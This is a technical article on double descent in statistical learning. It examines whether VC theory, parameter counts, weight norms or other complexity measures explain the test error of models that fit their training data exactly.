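# Double descent and VC theory: which measure of complexity controls the error of models that fit their training data exactly

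## The double descent curve and the theory it seemed to contradict

In double descent, a statistical model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then climbs to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named the pattern and showed it in random-feature models, tree ensembles and a small neural network.

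The second fall drew attention because it seemed to contradict standard teaching. Textbooks warned that a model flexible enough to fit every training example, including random errors, would predict poorly. VC theory, the mathematical theory of learning that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began in the late 1960s, seemed to prove this. Yet large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the theory fails for such models, does not apply to them, or works with the right measure of complexity.

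### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

A learning problem starts from n training examples, each pairing an input x, such as an image, with a label y, such as the digit in the image. Theorists usually assume that the examples come independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution. The goal is to find a predictor, a function from inputs to labels, that does well on new examples from the same distribution. A loss function scores each prediction. In regression, where the label is a number, the loss is usually the squared difference between prediction and label. In classification, it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

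A predictor's training error is its average loss over the n examples. Its test error is its expected loss on a new example. We can't compute the test error exactly because the distribution is unknown, but we can estimate it on examples held out from training.

The hypothesis class is the set of all functions that a learning method may choose from, such as all straight lines, or every function that a network with a given layout can compute as its weights vary. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the function in the class with the lowest training error. Ordinary least-squares regression is ERM with squared loss.

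If the class is too small, none of its functions follows the real pattern, and training and test error are both high. Enlarging the class lowers the training error, but past some point the model starts to fit accidents of the sample. Overfitting means having a low training error but a much higher test error. Interpolation means fitting the training data exactly, including its noise, and the interpolation threshold is the model size at which training error first reaches zero. Interpolation concerns only the training error, and much of the surprise at double descent came from equating it with overfitting, which also depends on the test error.

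For squared loss, expected test error is exactly the sum of noise, bias and variance. The noise is the error due to the part of the label that no predictor could foresee. The other two terms are defined by drawing many training sets of the same size and fitting the model to each. The bias term is the squared gap between the average of the fitted predictors and the true function, and the variance is the average squared distance of the individual fits from their average. Excess risk is expected test error minus the noise, so here it is bias plus variance.

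In the classical account, bias falls and variance rises as the class grows. Test error plotted against size therefore traces a U, and the best model sits at the bottom. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the 2001 textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, drew the corollary that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". (Hastie turns up again below, as first author of a paper on settings where large interpolating models do best.)

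The split into bias and variance is an algebraic identity, so double descent does not contradict it. Double descent contradicts the further assumption that variance keeps rising with model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, attributes the effect mainly to variance, which can explode near the threshold for fitting the training data exactly and then shrink beyond it, provided the method for choosing among the exact fits is benign.

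### What VC theory guarantees

VC theory addresses a question that comes before the U: when is a low training error evidence of a low test error?

If a function is fixed in advance, its training error is an average over n independent examples, so it approaches the test error as n grows. This argument fails for ERM, which uses the data to select a function with low training error. In a large class, some function will match the sample by luck. Uniform convergence rules this out. It holds when the largest gap between training and test error in the class shrinks to zero as n grows. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, gives the central theorem. For bounded losses, ERM is guaranteed to approach the lowest test error in the class if and only if training errors converge uniformly to test errors (strictly, only in the direction where the training error is too optimistic).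 An analysis of ERM along these lines has to be a worst-case analysis, because uniform convergence depends on the function with the largest gap.

To say which classes have this property, Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured how rich a class is by its ability to produce arbitrary labels. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points 0 or 1, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

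Threshold rules on a single number x, which output 1 when x exceeds some t and 0 otherwise, have VC dimension 1. They can shatter one point, say x = 3, because t = 2 labels it 1 and t = 4 labels it 0. No two points can be shattered, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger. With two input numbers and straight lines as the dividing rules, the VC dimension is 3. Lines can give the corners of a triangle all eight labellings, but no arrangement of four points can take all sixteen. On the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. In general, linear rules on p inputs have VC dimension p + 1.

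Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gives the bound that follows for classification. Take a class of VC dimension h. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the n examples, every function in the class satisfies

test error < training error + √( [h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η] / n ).

With 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, the added term is about 0.25 when h = 100 and about 0.63 when h = 1,000. It passes 1 at roughly h = 3,700, beyond which the bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A sharper version exists for functions with zero training error, but it also depends on the ratio of h to n. Vapnik warns that when there are few examples per unit of VC dimension, even a training error of zero "does not guarantee a small probability of error".

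Vapnik and Chervonenkis set out the remedy, structural risk minimisation (SRM), in a 1974 book. The designer first arranges the hypothesis class into a structure, a nested sequence of subclasses with increasing VC dimension. The designer then finds the function with the lowest training error in each subclass, adds to that error a penalty that grows with the VC dimension, and keeps the function with the smallest sum. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues (1991), in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, describe this as tuning a classifier's capacity to the amount of training data. The designer chooses how to order the subclasses. For neural networks, Vapnik suggests ordering them by the number of hidden units or by a limit on the size of the weights, for example.

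SRM had also succeeded in practice. Vapnik reports a 5.1% error rate for a five-layer network trained with plain ERM on handwritten and printed digits from the US postal service, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test examples. Training with a special form of weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the error rate to 4.1%.

Suppose the structure orders networks by their number of hidden units. Along the sequence the training error falls and the penalty rises, so their sum traces a U. Once the training error reaches zero, the sum can only rise with the penalty, so the bound has no second descent. This conflicts with double descent less than it seems to, because the bound is only an upper limit on the test error, and a penalty above 1 is compatible with any test error. VC theory gives no guarantee for very large classes, and readers tended to take that as a prediction of failure.

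### The experiments of Belkin and colleagues

Belkin and colleagues equated capacity with the number of parameters and plotted training and test error well past the interpolation threshold.

Belkin and colleagues' cleanest case is the random Fourier feature model. Each feature is a fixed wave, computed by feeding the inner product of the input x and a random vector v into a complex exponential. The N random vectors are drawn once and stay fixed. Training sets only the N coefficients that weight the features in the sum, so the model amounts to a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, and fitting it is linear regression. The data were 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the model had one output for each digit. Where several sets of coefficients tied for the lowest training error, they chose the set with the smallest sum of squares.

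For small N the test error followed the classical U. It peaked at N = 10,000, one feature per example, where the model could no longer classify digits at all. Past that point the error fell steeply and ended up below its earlier minimum. The limiting model with infinitely many features, a kernel machine, had a lower test error than any model with finite N. The size of the coefficients also peaked at N = 10,000 and then fell. Similar curves appeared on subsets of four other datasets, which contained photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts.

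The neural network, which was harder to study, had one layer of H hidden units and trained on 4,000 MNIST images, each with 784 pixels, to produce ten outputs. That makes 785H + 10(H + 1) parameters. Test error peaked where the number of parameters equaled the number of examples times the number of classes, here 40,000, or about 50 hidden units. The number of examples is multiplied by the number of classes because the network has to match ten outputs for each image.

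Small networks are sensitive to their starting weights and can get stuck at poor fits. Belkin and colleagues therefore started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of the next smaller one, and each network above it from random weights. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) objects that the second descent on MNIST begins exactly where the starting procedure changes, so it may be an artefact of the change. The original experiments also tried random starting weights at every size, which partly answers the objection. The curves were much noisier and the training error no longer fell steadily, but Belkin and colleagues could still make out the double descent. The networks do provide evidence of double descent, but it is a good deal weaker than the evidence from random features.

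A decision tree splits the inputs into regions, one for each leaf, and a tree with as many leaves as examples can fit all of them. Adding leaves beyond that achieves nothing, so Belkin and colleagues first added leaves until a single tree fitted the 10,000 images, then added trees and averaged their predictions, as a random forest does. Test error peaked near the switch and fell again as they added trees. The horizontal axis counts leaves on the left and trees on the right, and later critics have questioned this change of units. Boosting, a method in which each new small tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, gave the same shape when the corrections were large. With smaller corrections, which restrain the fit, the double descent was less apparent.

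That last detail helps explain why few people had noticed the shape. Practitioners nearly always restrain their models, by penalising large weights or by stopping training once the error on held-out data no longer improves, and both methods flatten the peak. The peak is also narrow, so a coarse search over model sizes can miss it. Some large models are also still below the threshold. By the rule of examples times classes, a model trained on ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes, would need something like a billion parameters to reach it, more than many of the networks that people were training on ImageNet at the time. Belkin and colleagues concluded that the classical U was the better guide for such networks.

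*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the double descent curve back to simulations by Vallet and co-workers in 1989 and a theoretical result by Opper and co-workers in 1990. It also points to Duin's curves on real data from 2000.

### Many exact fits, one algorithm

In a linear model below the threshold, ERM usually determines the weights, because only one set has the lowest training error. Above the threshold, infinitely many sets of weights have zero training error, and ERM provides no basis for choosing between them.

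The smallest case is a linear model with two weights and one training example. Let the input be (1, 1) and the label 2. Any weights with b₁ + b₂ = 2 fit exactly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (10, −8). On a new input (1, −1), these predict 0, 2 and 18. Training error cannot distinguish the three sets of weights, even though their predictions on new data differ widely.

In practice the training algorithm determines which of the exactly fitting solutions we get. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. In the example that direction is always a multiple of the input (1, 1), so weights that start at (0, 0) move along the diagonal and stop at (1, 1). This solution, called the minimum-norm interpolator, has the smallest sum of squared weights of all those that fit: 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0) and 164 for (10, −8). The same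 argument works for linear regression in general. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. With a small enough step size, gradient descent from zero converges to a least-squares solution and never leaves the space that the training inputs span, and the only least-squares solution in that space is the minimum-norm one. The result depends on the starting weights. From (5, −5), gradient descent ends at (6, −4), which also fits exactly but has a sum of squared weights of 52. This is one reason to pay attention to the starting weights in the network experiment.

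The minimum-norm interpolator became the standard object of study because a common algorithm returns it and, for linear models, one can write it down and analyse it. Belkin and colleagues also used it to explain the second descent. A larger class contains more functions that fit the data, so the smallest norm among them can be smaller. They argue that a small norm corresponds to a smooth function, which suits most real problems. In an illustration with ten data points, the exact fit had a scaled norm of about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000, and the second curve looks much smoother. For labels without noise, they prove a bound on the error of any interpolating function, and the bound tightens as the function's norm shrinks. For noisy labels they have only experiments, and whether a small norm is enough in that case is disputed.

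### A solvable example

The simplest model with an exact double descent curve is linear regression with isotropic inputs, meaning inputs that vary equally in every direction. Hastie and colleagues assume that each label is a weighted sum of p input features plus noise. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Write r² for the sum of the squared true weights (the signal strength), s² for the variance of the noise, and g = p/n for the number of parameters per example. As p and n grow together with g fixed, the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution approaches

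- s²g/(1 − g) when g < 1, and
- r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) when g > 1.

Below the threshold, least squares has a single solution, which is unbiased, so the whole excess risk is variance. Above it, the minimum-norm solution has to lie in the space spanned by the n training inputs, which has n dimensions out of p. A random subspace of that size captures on average a fraction n/p = 1/g of the squared length of the true weights. Losing the rest gives the bias r²(1 − 1/g).

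The variance depends on how evenly the training inputs cover their space. If X is the matrix with one row per example and one column per feature, the variance is s² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the inverse of XᵀX. For Gaussian features, a standard result gives an expected trace of p/(n − p − 1), which tends to g/(1 − g). Above the threshold, p and n swap places, giving n/(p − n − 1), which tends to 1/(g − 1). Both limits go to infinity as p approaches n. Near that point the training inputs barely vary in some directions, and fitting the labels exactly means dividing their noise by a number close to zero. As p grows past n, the inputs become nearly perpendicular to one another, the small divisors disappear, and the variance falls again.

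Now set r² = 4 and s² = 1.

| Parameters per example (g) | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.71 |

Ignoring the data and always predicting zero gives an excess risk of 4. Past the threshold, the fitted model does better than that only when g exceeds 4/3. Its lowest excess risk is 3, at g = 2. After that, the loss of signal outweighs the fall in variance, and the excess risk rises back towards 4, because with very many features the minimum-norm weights capture almost none of the signal. The second descent is therefore steep, but it never reaches the level of a small model, since below the threshold every regression with g under 0.75 has an excess risk below 3.

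In this example all p features matter and the total signal is the same for every p, so changing p to move along the g axis changes the problem as well as the size of the model. It can be more natural to hold p at 100 and vary the number of examples. The limiting formula then gives an excess risk of 3 with 50 examples, about 9.4 with 90 and 1 with 200, so adding data can make the excess risk larger.

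Large models do much better in other settings. When the true function also depends on features that the model leaves out, adding features can reduce the bias, and Hastie and colleagues show that the lowest risk can then occur past the interpolation threshold. In their latent-space model, where each feature is a noisy view of a few hidden variables, the risk can keep falling as features are added. This is closer to what people see with neural networks. The isotropic example is a strict test for any proposed measure of complexity because its second descent brings no overall benefit.

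Ridge regression can avoid the peak by adding a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which gives up the exact fit. Hastie and colleagues prove that, with the best choice of penalty, it has lower risk than the minimum-norm interpolator at every value of g in the isotropic model. With r² = 4 and s² = 1, the best penalty reduces the excess risk at the threshold from infinity to about 1.6. The gap in error between two methods with the same parameter count and the same data can therefore be arbitrarily large, which is already a problem for using the parameter count to measure complexity.

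### What belongs on the horizontal axis

All these curves plot error against parameters, or parameters per example. Linear functions of p features have VC dimension p + 1, so plotting error against the VC dimension of the whole class in the isotropic example would not change the curve's shape. Researchers have proposed several replacements: a VC dimension that depends on the norm of the weights, an effective number of parameters, an effective rank of the input data, and the length of the shortest description of the model. Most were proposed in the hope that the second descent reflects a poor choice of horizontal axis, and that a better one would restore the single U-shaped curve.

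A replacement measure of complexity has to be defined without reference to the test error. Otherwise the U-shaped curve returns by construction, a fault that *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* finds in one earlier proposal. There is also no settled theory to check candidate measures against. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review from November 2026, rigorous results describe the peak in solvable models such as linear regression and random features, but a complete theoretical account "remains elusive". *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, from the same month, says it is unresolved which part of a neural network's test loss produces the peak and why that part recovers as the network grows.

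The question is then which measure of complexity to put on the horizontal axis, and whether any choice restores a single U-shaped curve. In the isotropic example, such a measure would have to reorder the models substantially. One ordering of the six models in the table that gives a U-shaped curve is g = 10, 4, 2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1, with excess risks of 3.71, 3.33, 3, 1, 9 and 10.4. This ordering treats a model with ten parameters per example as simpler than one with half a parameter per example, and the most complex model is the one with barely enough parameters to fit its data exactly.

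## The case for and against parameter count and the size of the hypothesis class

The number of parameters is the oldest candidate for the horizontal axis and the easiest to compute. It predicts where the peak falls, so double descent does not prove the count useless, as people often claim. In linear regression with noisy labels, the peak is at p = n for almost any distribution of inputs. *A Universal Trade-off Between the Model Size, Test Loss, and Training Loss* (Ghosh and Belkin, 2022) cites David Holzmüller's proof that the minimum-norm interpolator has an expected excess risk of at least s²n/(p − n + 1) when p ≥ n. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, this lower bound is 100 at p = 100, about 1 at p = 200 and 0.11 at p = 1,000. Belkin and colleagues also found peaks on MNIST where simple counting predicted them.

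The parameter count also equals the VC dimension in the simplest cases, such as linear rules. Van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7*, gives axis-aligned rectangles as another example and adds that the two numbers match for "some (not all!)" classes.

### Weights and layers in neural networks

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network with W parameters and L layers lies between

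c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W,

where c and C are constants. Practical networks have far fewer layers than parameters, so the two logarithms are of the same order. At a fixed depth, the parameter count therefore gives the capacity of the most flexible network up to a constant and a logarithm.

The factor L is there because one weight can store many labels. Suppose a network must be able to produce any labelling of 10,000 points, arranged in 1,000 groups of ten. We can encode each group's ten labels as the binary digits of one number and use that number as a weight. The first layer selects the group's weight, and the later layers extract its digits one at a time until they reach the label for the given point. By the formula in the proof, this takes 53 layers and 1,322 parameters, so the VC dimension is at least 10,000, more than seven times the parameter count.

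The lower bound holds for a network that Bartlett and colleagues built to prove it, and an ordinary network of the same size may have a smaller VC dimension. In the upper bound, weights near the input add more than weights near the output, because their output passes through more layers.

### A trade-off stated in raw counts

Ghosh and Belkin's own result is the best recent argument for counting. It covers every method that outputs a linear predictor on p features, including one that somehow knows the true weights. Let t be the training loss divided by the noise variance s², so that t = 0 means an exact fit and t = 1 means a training loss equal to the noise. If t is below 1, the expected excess risk is at least

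s² (n/p) (1 − √t)².

The proof needs very little: labels with finite variance, noise of at least s² at every input, and a feature matrix of full rank.

A rough calculation for p much larger than n shows where the terms come from. If the features are scaled to be uncorrelated with variance one, the excess risk is the squared length of the error in the weights. Each training input has a squared length of about p, so shifting the prediction there by e requires a weight change of squared length e²/p. The n inputs are nearly perpendicular, so these squared lengths add, and fitting noise of variance s² at every input adds about s²n/p to the excess risk. A method that stops at training loss ts² needs to fit only a fraction 1 − √t of the noise.

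For Gaussian features and an exact fit, Ghosh and Belkin tighten the lower bound to s²n/(p − n). The comparison below uses the isotropic example with signal strength 4 and noise variance 1.

| Parameters per example | General floor | Gaussian floor | Minimum-norm interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.71 |

In the Gaussian case, the lower bound on the excess risk of any method that fits the data exactly equals the variance of the minimum-norm interpolator. The parameter count determines this variance, and the rest of the interpolator's excess risk is bias.

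A linear predictor with low excess risk must therefore either have a training loss close to the noise level, which Ghosh and Belkin call "classical", or have many more parameters than examples, which they call "modern". Bringing the excess risk below 1% of the noise variance takes at least 100 parameters per example if the predictor fits the training data exactly, and at least 25 if its training loss is a quarter of the noise level.

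The same calculations show that the peak shrinks quickly once the fit is not exact. With Gaussian features and p = n, the lowest excess risk that any method can reach is s²(1/(4t) + t/4 − 1/2). This is infinite for an exact fit, about 24.5s² when the training loss is 1% of the noise, and about 2s² when it is 10%. Far past the threshold, small changes in t make little difference. Since practitioners usually stop training before the loss reaches zero, Ghosh and Belkin think the tail of the curve matters more in practice than the peak.

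This result is an odd defence of parameter count, though, because its lower bound on error falls as p grows past the threshold. A larger count therefore permits a lower error, and a penalty that increases with p has the wrong sign. The bound can also be far below the actual error. In the isotropic example, it drops towards zero while the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution rises back towards 4.

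### One parameter and infinite VC dimension

The number of parameters in a hypothesis class does not determine its capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, recall an example Vapnik used, the class of rules that output 1 when sin(αx) is positive and 0 otherwise. This class has a single parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension.

To see why, take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 with the labels 1, 0 and 1. Start with α = π and add 10ⁱπ for every point 10⁻ⁱ whose label is 0. Only the second point has label 0, so α = π + 100π = 101π. The three products αx are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and their sines are positive, negative and positive, as required. This works for any number of points of the form 10⁻ⁱ and any labels, because each added term changes αx by half a turn at its own point, by whole turns at larger points and by very little at smaller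 ones.

Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that a parametrisation is only one way of describing a class, and that the number of parameters has no necessary connection to the class's flexibility. A defender of counting can reply that the example depends on unlimited precision. To fit n points, α needs about n digits, and the weights in the ReLU construction similarly store labels as digits. If each of W weights has 32 bits, the class contains at most 2^(32W) functions. Shattering h points takes 2^h functions, so the VC dimension is at most 32W. The parameter count therefore still bounds the VC dimension of any model on a real computer, but the bound is of no use for a model with more weights than training examples.

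Limiting the size of α also makes the VC dimension of the sine class finite. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and α runs from 0 to 1,000, the label of each point flips at most 318 times as α increases, so twelve points can take at most 3,818 labellings. Shattering them would require 4,096, so the VC dimension is at most 11.

### The size of the weights

Peter Bartlett proved a similar result for neural networks two decades before the ReLU bounds. *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998) shows that the test error of a network with small weights depends on the size of the weights and hardly at all on their number.

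The proof replaces the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension. A class shatters a set of points at scale m if each point can be given a reference level such that, for every labelling, some function in the class lies at least m above the level at the points labelled 1 and at least m below it at the others. The fat-shattering dimension at scale m is the size of the largest such set. A set no longer counts as shattered if the class can produce some of its labellings only by smaller margins. The conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, gives the example of two-layer networks with any number of parameters but a limit on the size of the weights. This class has infinite VC dimension but finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale.

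The bound on test error then has two terms. The first is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right by a margin of less than m, and the second is a penalty that grows with d, the fat-shattering dimension at scale m/16. For a two-layer network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are smooth and bounded, suppose the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most A and no input exceeds B in size. Then d is at most of the order of B²A⁶ log p/m⁴, where p is the number of inputs, and this limit does not depend on the number of hidden units.

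The bound is numerically weak. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, its penalty passes 1 once d reaches 19, whereas the penalty in Vapnik's bound stays below 1 up to a VC dimension of about 3,700. The exponent on A also rises with depth, from 6 for two layers to 30 for five. But Bartlett identified a quantity that can stay small while the parameter count grows without limit, and explained why weight decay might help. His theorems do not cover ReLU units, whose outputs are unbounded.

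### The random-label experiments

Theorists in the mid-2010s still hoped to find a sense in which the networks people actually train form a simple class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) checked this with a randomisation test in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers once on the real data and once on a copy in which they had replaced every label with a random one, which left no relationship between images and labels to learn.

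Most runs used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of Inception, a convolutional network, with and without batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer. They also trained a small AlexNet, an older convolutional design, and two fully connected networks, with one and three hidden layers of 512 units. All the models had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. The table gives percentage accuracies for models trained without weight decay or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images).

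| Network | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With random labels, every network memorised almost the whole training set and then did no better than guessing on new images.

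Zhang and colleagues trained Inception V3 on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. With random labels, and without retuning any training settings for them, the network reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy. Guessing gives 0.1%. With the true labels and no regularisation, it reached 59.80% test accuracy.

The networks also memorised random labels quickly. Zhang and colleagues report that random labels lengthened training by only a "small constant factor", and Lawrence Chan's retrospective, *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), puts the factor at 1.5 to 3.5. According to a comment below Chan's essay, if VC dimension had been the right account, the networks would have failed to fit random labels or would have needed something like a hundred times as many steps.

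The networks also fitted images with scrambled pixels and images of pure Gaussian noise, and they fitted the noise images faster than they fitted random labels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily to 90% as the share of corrupted labels increased. So a network can memorise the corrupted labels and still learn part of the pattern in the correct ones. Weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels, but not the other networks. On ImageNet, Inception V3 still memorised 91% of the random labels when trained with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

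Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points with d inputs. The network projects the points onto a line and gives each hidden unit a threshold just below one of them. Each unit responds only to its own point and those beyond it, so the output weights can be set in order, each to fit the next label. For CIFAR10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, about 102,000 weights are enough, far fewer than the tested networks had.

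### What the experiments exclude

The argument from these results runs as follows, with the small Inception network as the example.

1. Its training error is zero with both kinds of label. Its test error is about 14% with the true labels and 90% with random ones.
2. The hypothesis class, the training algorithm and its settings, the images and the number of examples are the same in both runs.
3. Suppose a guarantee has the form "test error is at most training error plus a penalty" and holds for every distribution of labels. Since it must hold for random labels, the penalty is at least 0.9.
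4. If the penalty depends only on the class, the algorithm, the images and the number of examples, it is at least 0.9 for the true labels too. The guarantee then allows a 90% error rate for a network that makes 14% errors, and guessing does as well as that.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) argue in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* that a complexity measure with the same value on real and randomised data cannot explain good performance on new data.

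Gradient descent may reach only a small part of the hypothesis class, but that does not make the architecture's nominal capacity irrelevant. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if the reachable part were simple, its members would have similar training and test errors. A network trained on random labels has a high test error, so it would also have a high training error. In practice its training error is zero, so the reachable part is also rich enough to memorise.

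The argument rules out parameter count and VC dimension as explanations. If a class can produce more than half of all two-way labellings of n points, a standard counting lemma shows that its VC dimension is at least n/2, and at that ratio the penalty in Vapnik's bound is already above 1. The argument also rules out the Rademacher complexity of the whole class, which measures how well its best function matches random labels on the given inputs, on average. For these networks it is close to its maximum. Uniform stability fails too, because it measures how much replacing one training example can change the loss in the worst case over all training sets, so it does not depend on the actual labels.

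Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, read the experiments as showing that we may learn "nothing at all" about test performance from training performance. This is right for training error alone, but not necessarily for training error combined with other facts about the trained network, such as its margins or the size of its weights, since these can differ between the two runs. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that Belkin made this point about margin bounds. Chan also makes it in *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, listing small weight norm, large margin and compressibility as properties that theorists could still use. Nagarajan and Kolter later criticized bounds of that kind on other grounds. Effective model complexity, which Nakkiran and co-workers define as the largest sample that a training procedure can fit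 almost perfectly, can also differ between the two runs because it depends on the distribution of the labels.

An effective rank computed from the inputs alone is the same for true and random labels, so by itself it cannot bound the gap between training and test error any better than the VC dimension can. It may still help predict excess risk, which is how far a model's error is above the lowest achievable error. The network trained on random labels has a 90% test error but almost no excess risk, because no model can beat guessing on that task.

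In the isotropic example, with two parameters per example, signal strength 4 and noise variance 1, the labels have variance 5 and the minimum-norm interpolator has a test error of 4, made up of noise 1 and excess risk 3. If the labels are replaced with pure noise of variance 5, the excess risk rises to 5 and the test error to 10, although the inputs, the parameter count and the training error of zero are unchanged. Always predicting zero has a test error of 5 in both cases, so the interpolator does better than this baseline with the real labels and worse with the random ones. The ratio of parameters to examples affects the test error in both cases, but it determines that error exactly only in combination with the signal strength and the noise variance.

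Noise imposes a further limit on every measure. If the best possible classifier is wrong on a fraction q of new examples, any classifier that fits its training data exactly has a gap of at least q between its training error and its error on new examples, however much data there is. Sterkenburg and colleagues take this to make bounds on the gap vacuous. That would be too strong a claim about every bound, since a bound of q + 0.01 would show that the classifier is nearly optimal. But standard bounds shrink towards zero as data grow, and a valid bound on this gap cannot fall below q.

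Chan calls the experiments an "effective death knell" for explaining deep learning through simplicity and generalisation bounds, but he limits the claim to measures that depend only on the hypothesis class and on properties of the algorithm that ignore the data. The claim is sound with that restriction. In a later essay, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, he softened his view of the field but still called the two results "genuinely damning" for older uniform-convergence and PAC-Bayes approaches. The random-label experiments do not support his claim about PAC-Bayes, because a PAC-Bayes penalty depends on how far the learned solution is from a prior fixed in advance, and it can be larger for a network that has memorised noise.

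*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) offers evidence that such a penalty depends on the labels. A Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution directly on functions, reproduces the CIFAR10 result by fitting noisy labels perfectly and still predicting reasonably well. The probability that the model assigns to the training labels before training, which corresponds to a PAC-Bayes bound, falls as more labels are altered.

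Structural risk minimisation can avoid the problem in a similar way, as another comment under Chan's first essay points out. Its penalty depends on the subclass that contains the chosen function, so a network trained on true labels can fall in a small subclass and one trained on random labels in a large one. Ordering the subclasses by the size of the weights might separate the two networks, but ordering them by parameter count cannot, because both networks have the same number of parameters.

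## The case that VC theory already explains the second descent

If SRM orders networks by the size of their weights, its penalty can differ between two networks with the same number of parameters. In *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent* (2022), Eng Hock Lee and Vladimir Cherkassky replace the parameter count in the classical VC bound with the norm of the weights, and claim that the bound then accounts for both descents. Two journal papers from 2024, *To understand double descent, we need to understand VC theory* and *Understanding Double Descent Using VC-Theoretical Framework*, continue the argument. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita also raised the question in *Do We Really Need a New Theory to Understand the Double-Descent?* (2022).

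Lee and Cherkassky argue that people misread VC theory by equating the VC dimension with the number of parameters and by using a bound that is much too loose when the training error is zero.

### The bound at zero training error

Lee and Cherkassky start from a more elaborate form of Vapnik's classification bound. With probability at least 1 − η, every function in a class of VC dimension h satisfies

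test error ≤ training error + (ε/2)(1 + √(1 + 4 × training error/ε)),

where ε = (a₁/n)[h(ln(a₂n/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)].

VC theory allows values of a₁ up to 4 and a₂ up to 2. The largest values are the worst case, for which the bound holds for any distribution of the data. Lee and Cherkassky set η to 4/√n, so with 800 examples the guarantee holds with 86% probability.

When the training error is zero, the square root equals 1 and the whole bound reduces to ε. With a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, and without the small confidence term −ln(η/4), this gives

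test error ≤ (3h/n)(ln(n/h) + 1).

So the penalty is of order h/n, ignoring the logarithm, while the bound in the first section has a penalty of order √(h/n). Bounds of the h/n type are called relative because the gap they allow depends on the size of the error. If ε is 1%, a training error of 10% gives a bound of 13.7%, and a training error of zero gives a bound of 1%.

Low error rates fluctuate less than high ones. With 800 examples, the training error of a fixed function typically differs from its test error by about 1.8 percentage points if the test error is 50%, and by about 0.35 points if it is 1%. A fixed function with a test error of 5% has about a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of making no mistakes on 800 examples. A training error of zero is therefore strong evidence of a low test error, and the bound needs a smaller allowance for the chance that a function from a large class fits the examples by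 luck.

The difference matters most for large samples. With h = 4.3, the worst-case constants and 800 examples, the square-root bound gives 20% and the relative bound 17%. With 80,000 examples, they give 2.6% and 0.28%. Van Erven states that, in general, a learner needs on the order of h/e² examples to bring the gap down to e for any distribution. When the training error is zero, on the order of h/e examples is enough, up to a logarithm.

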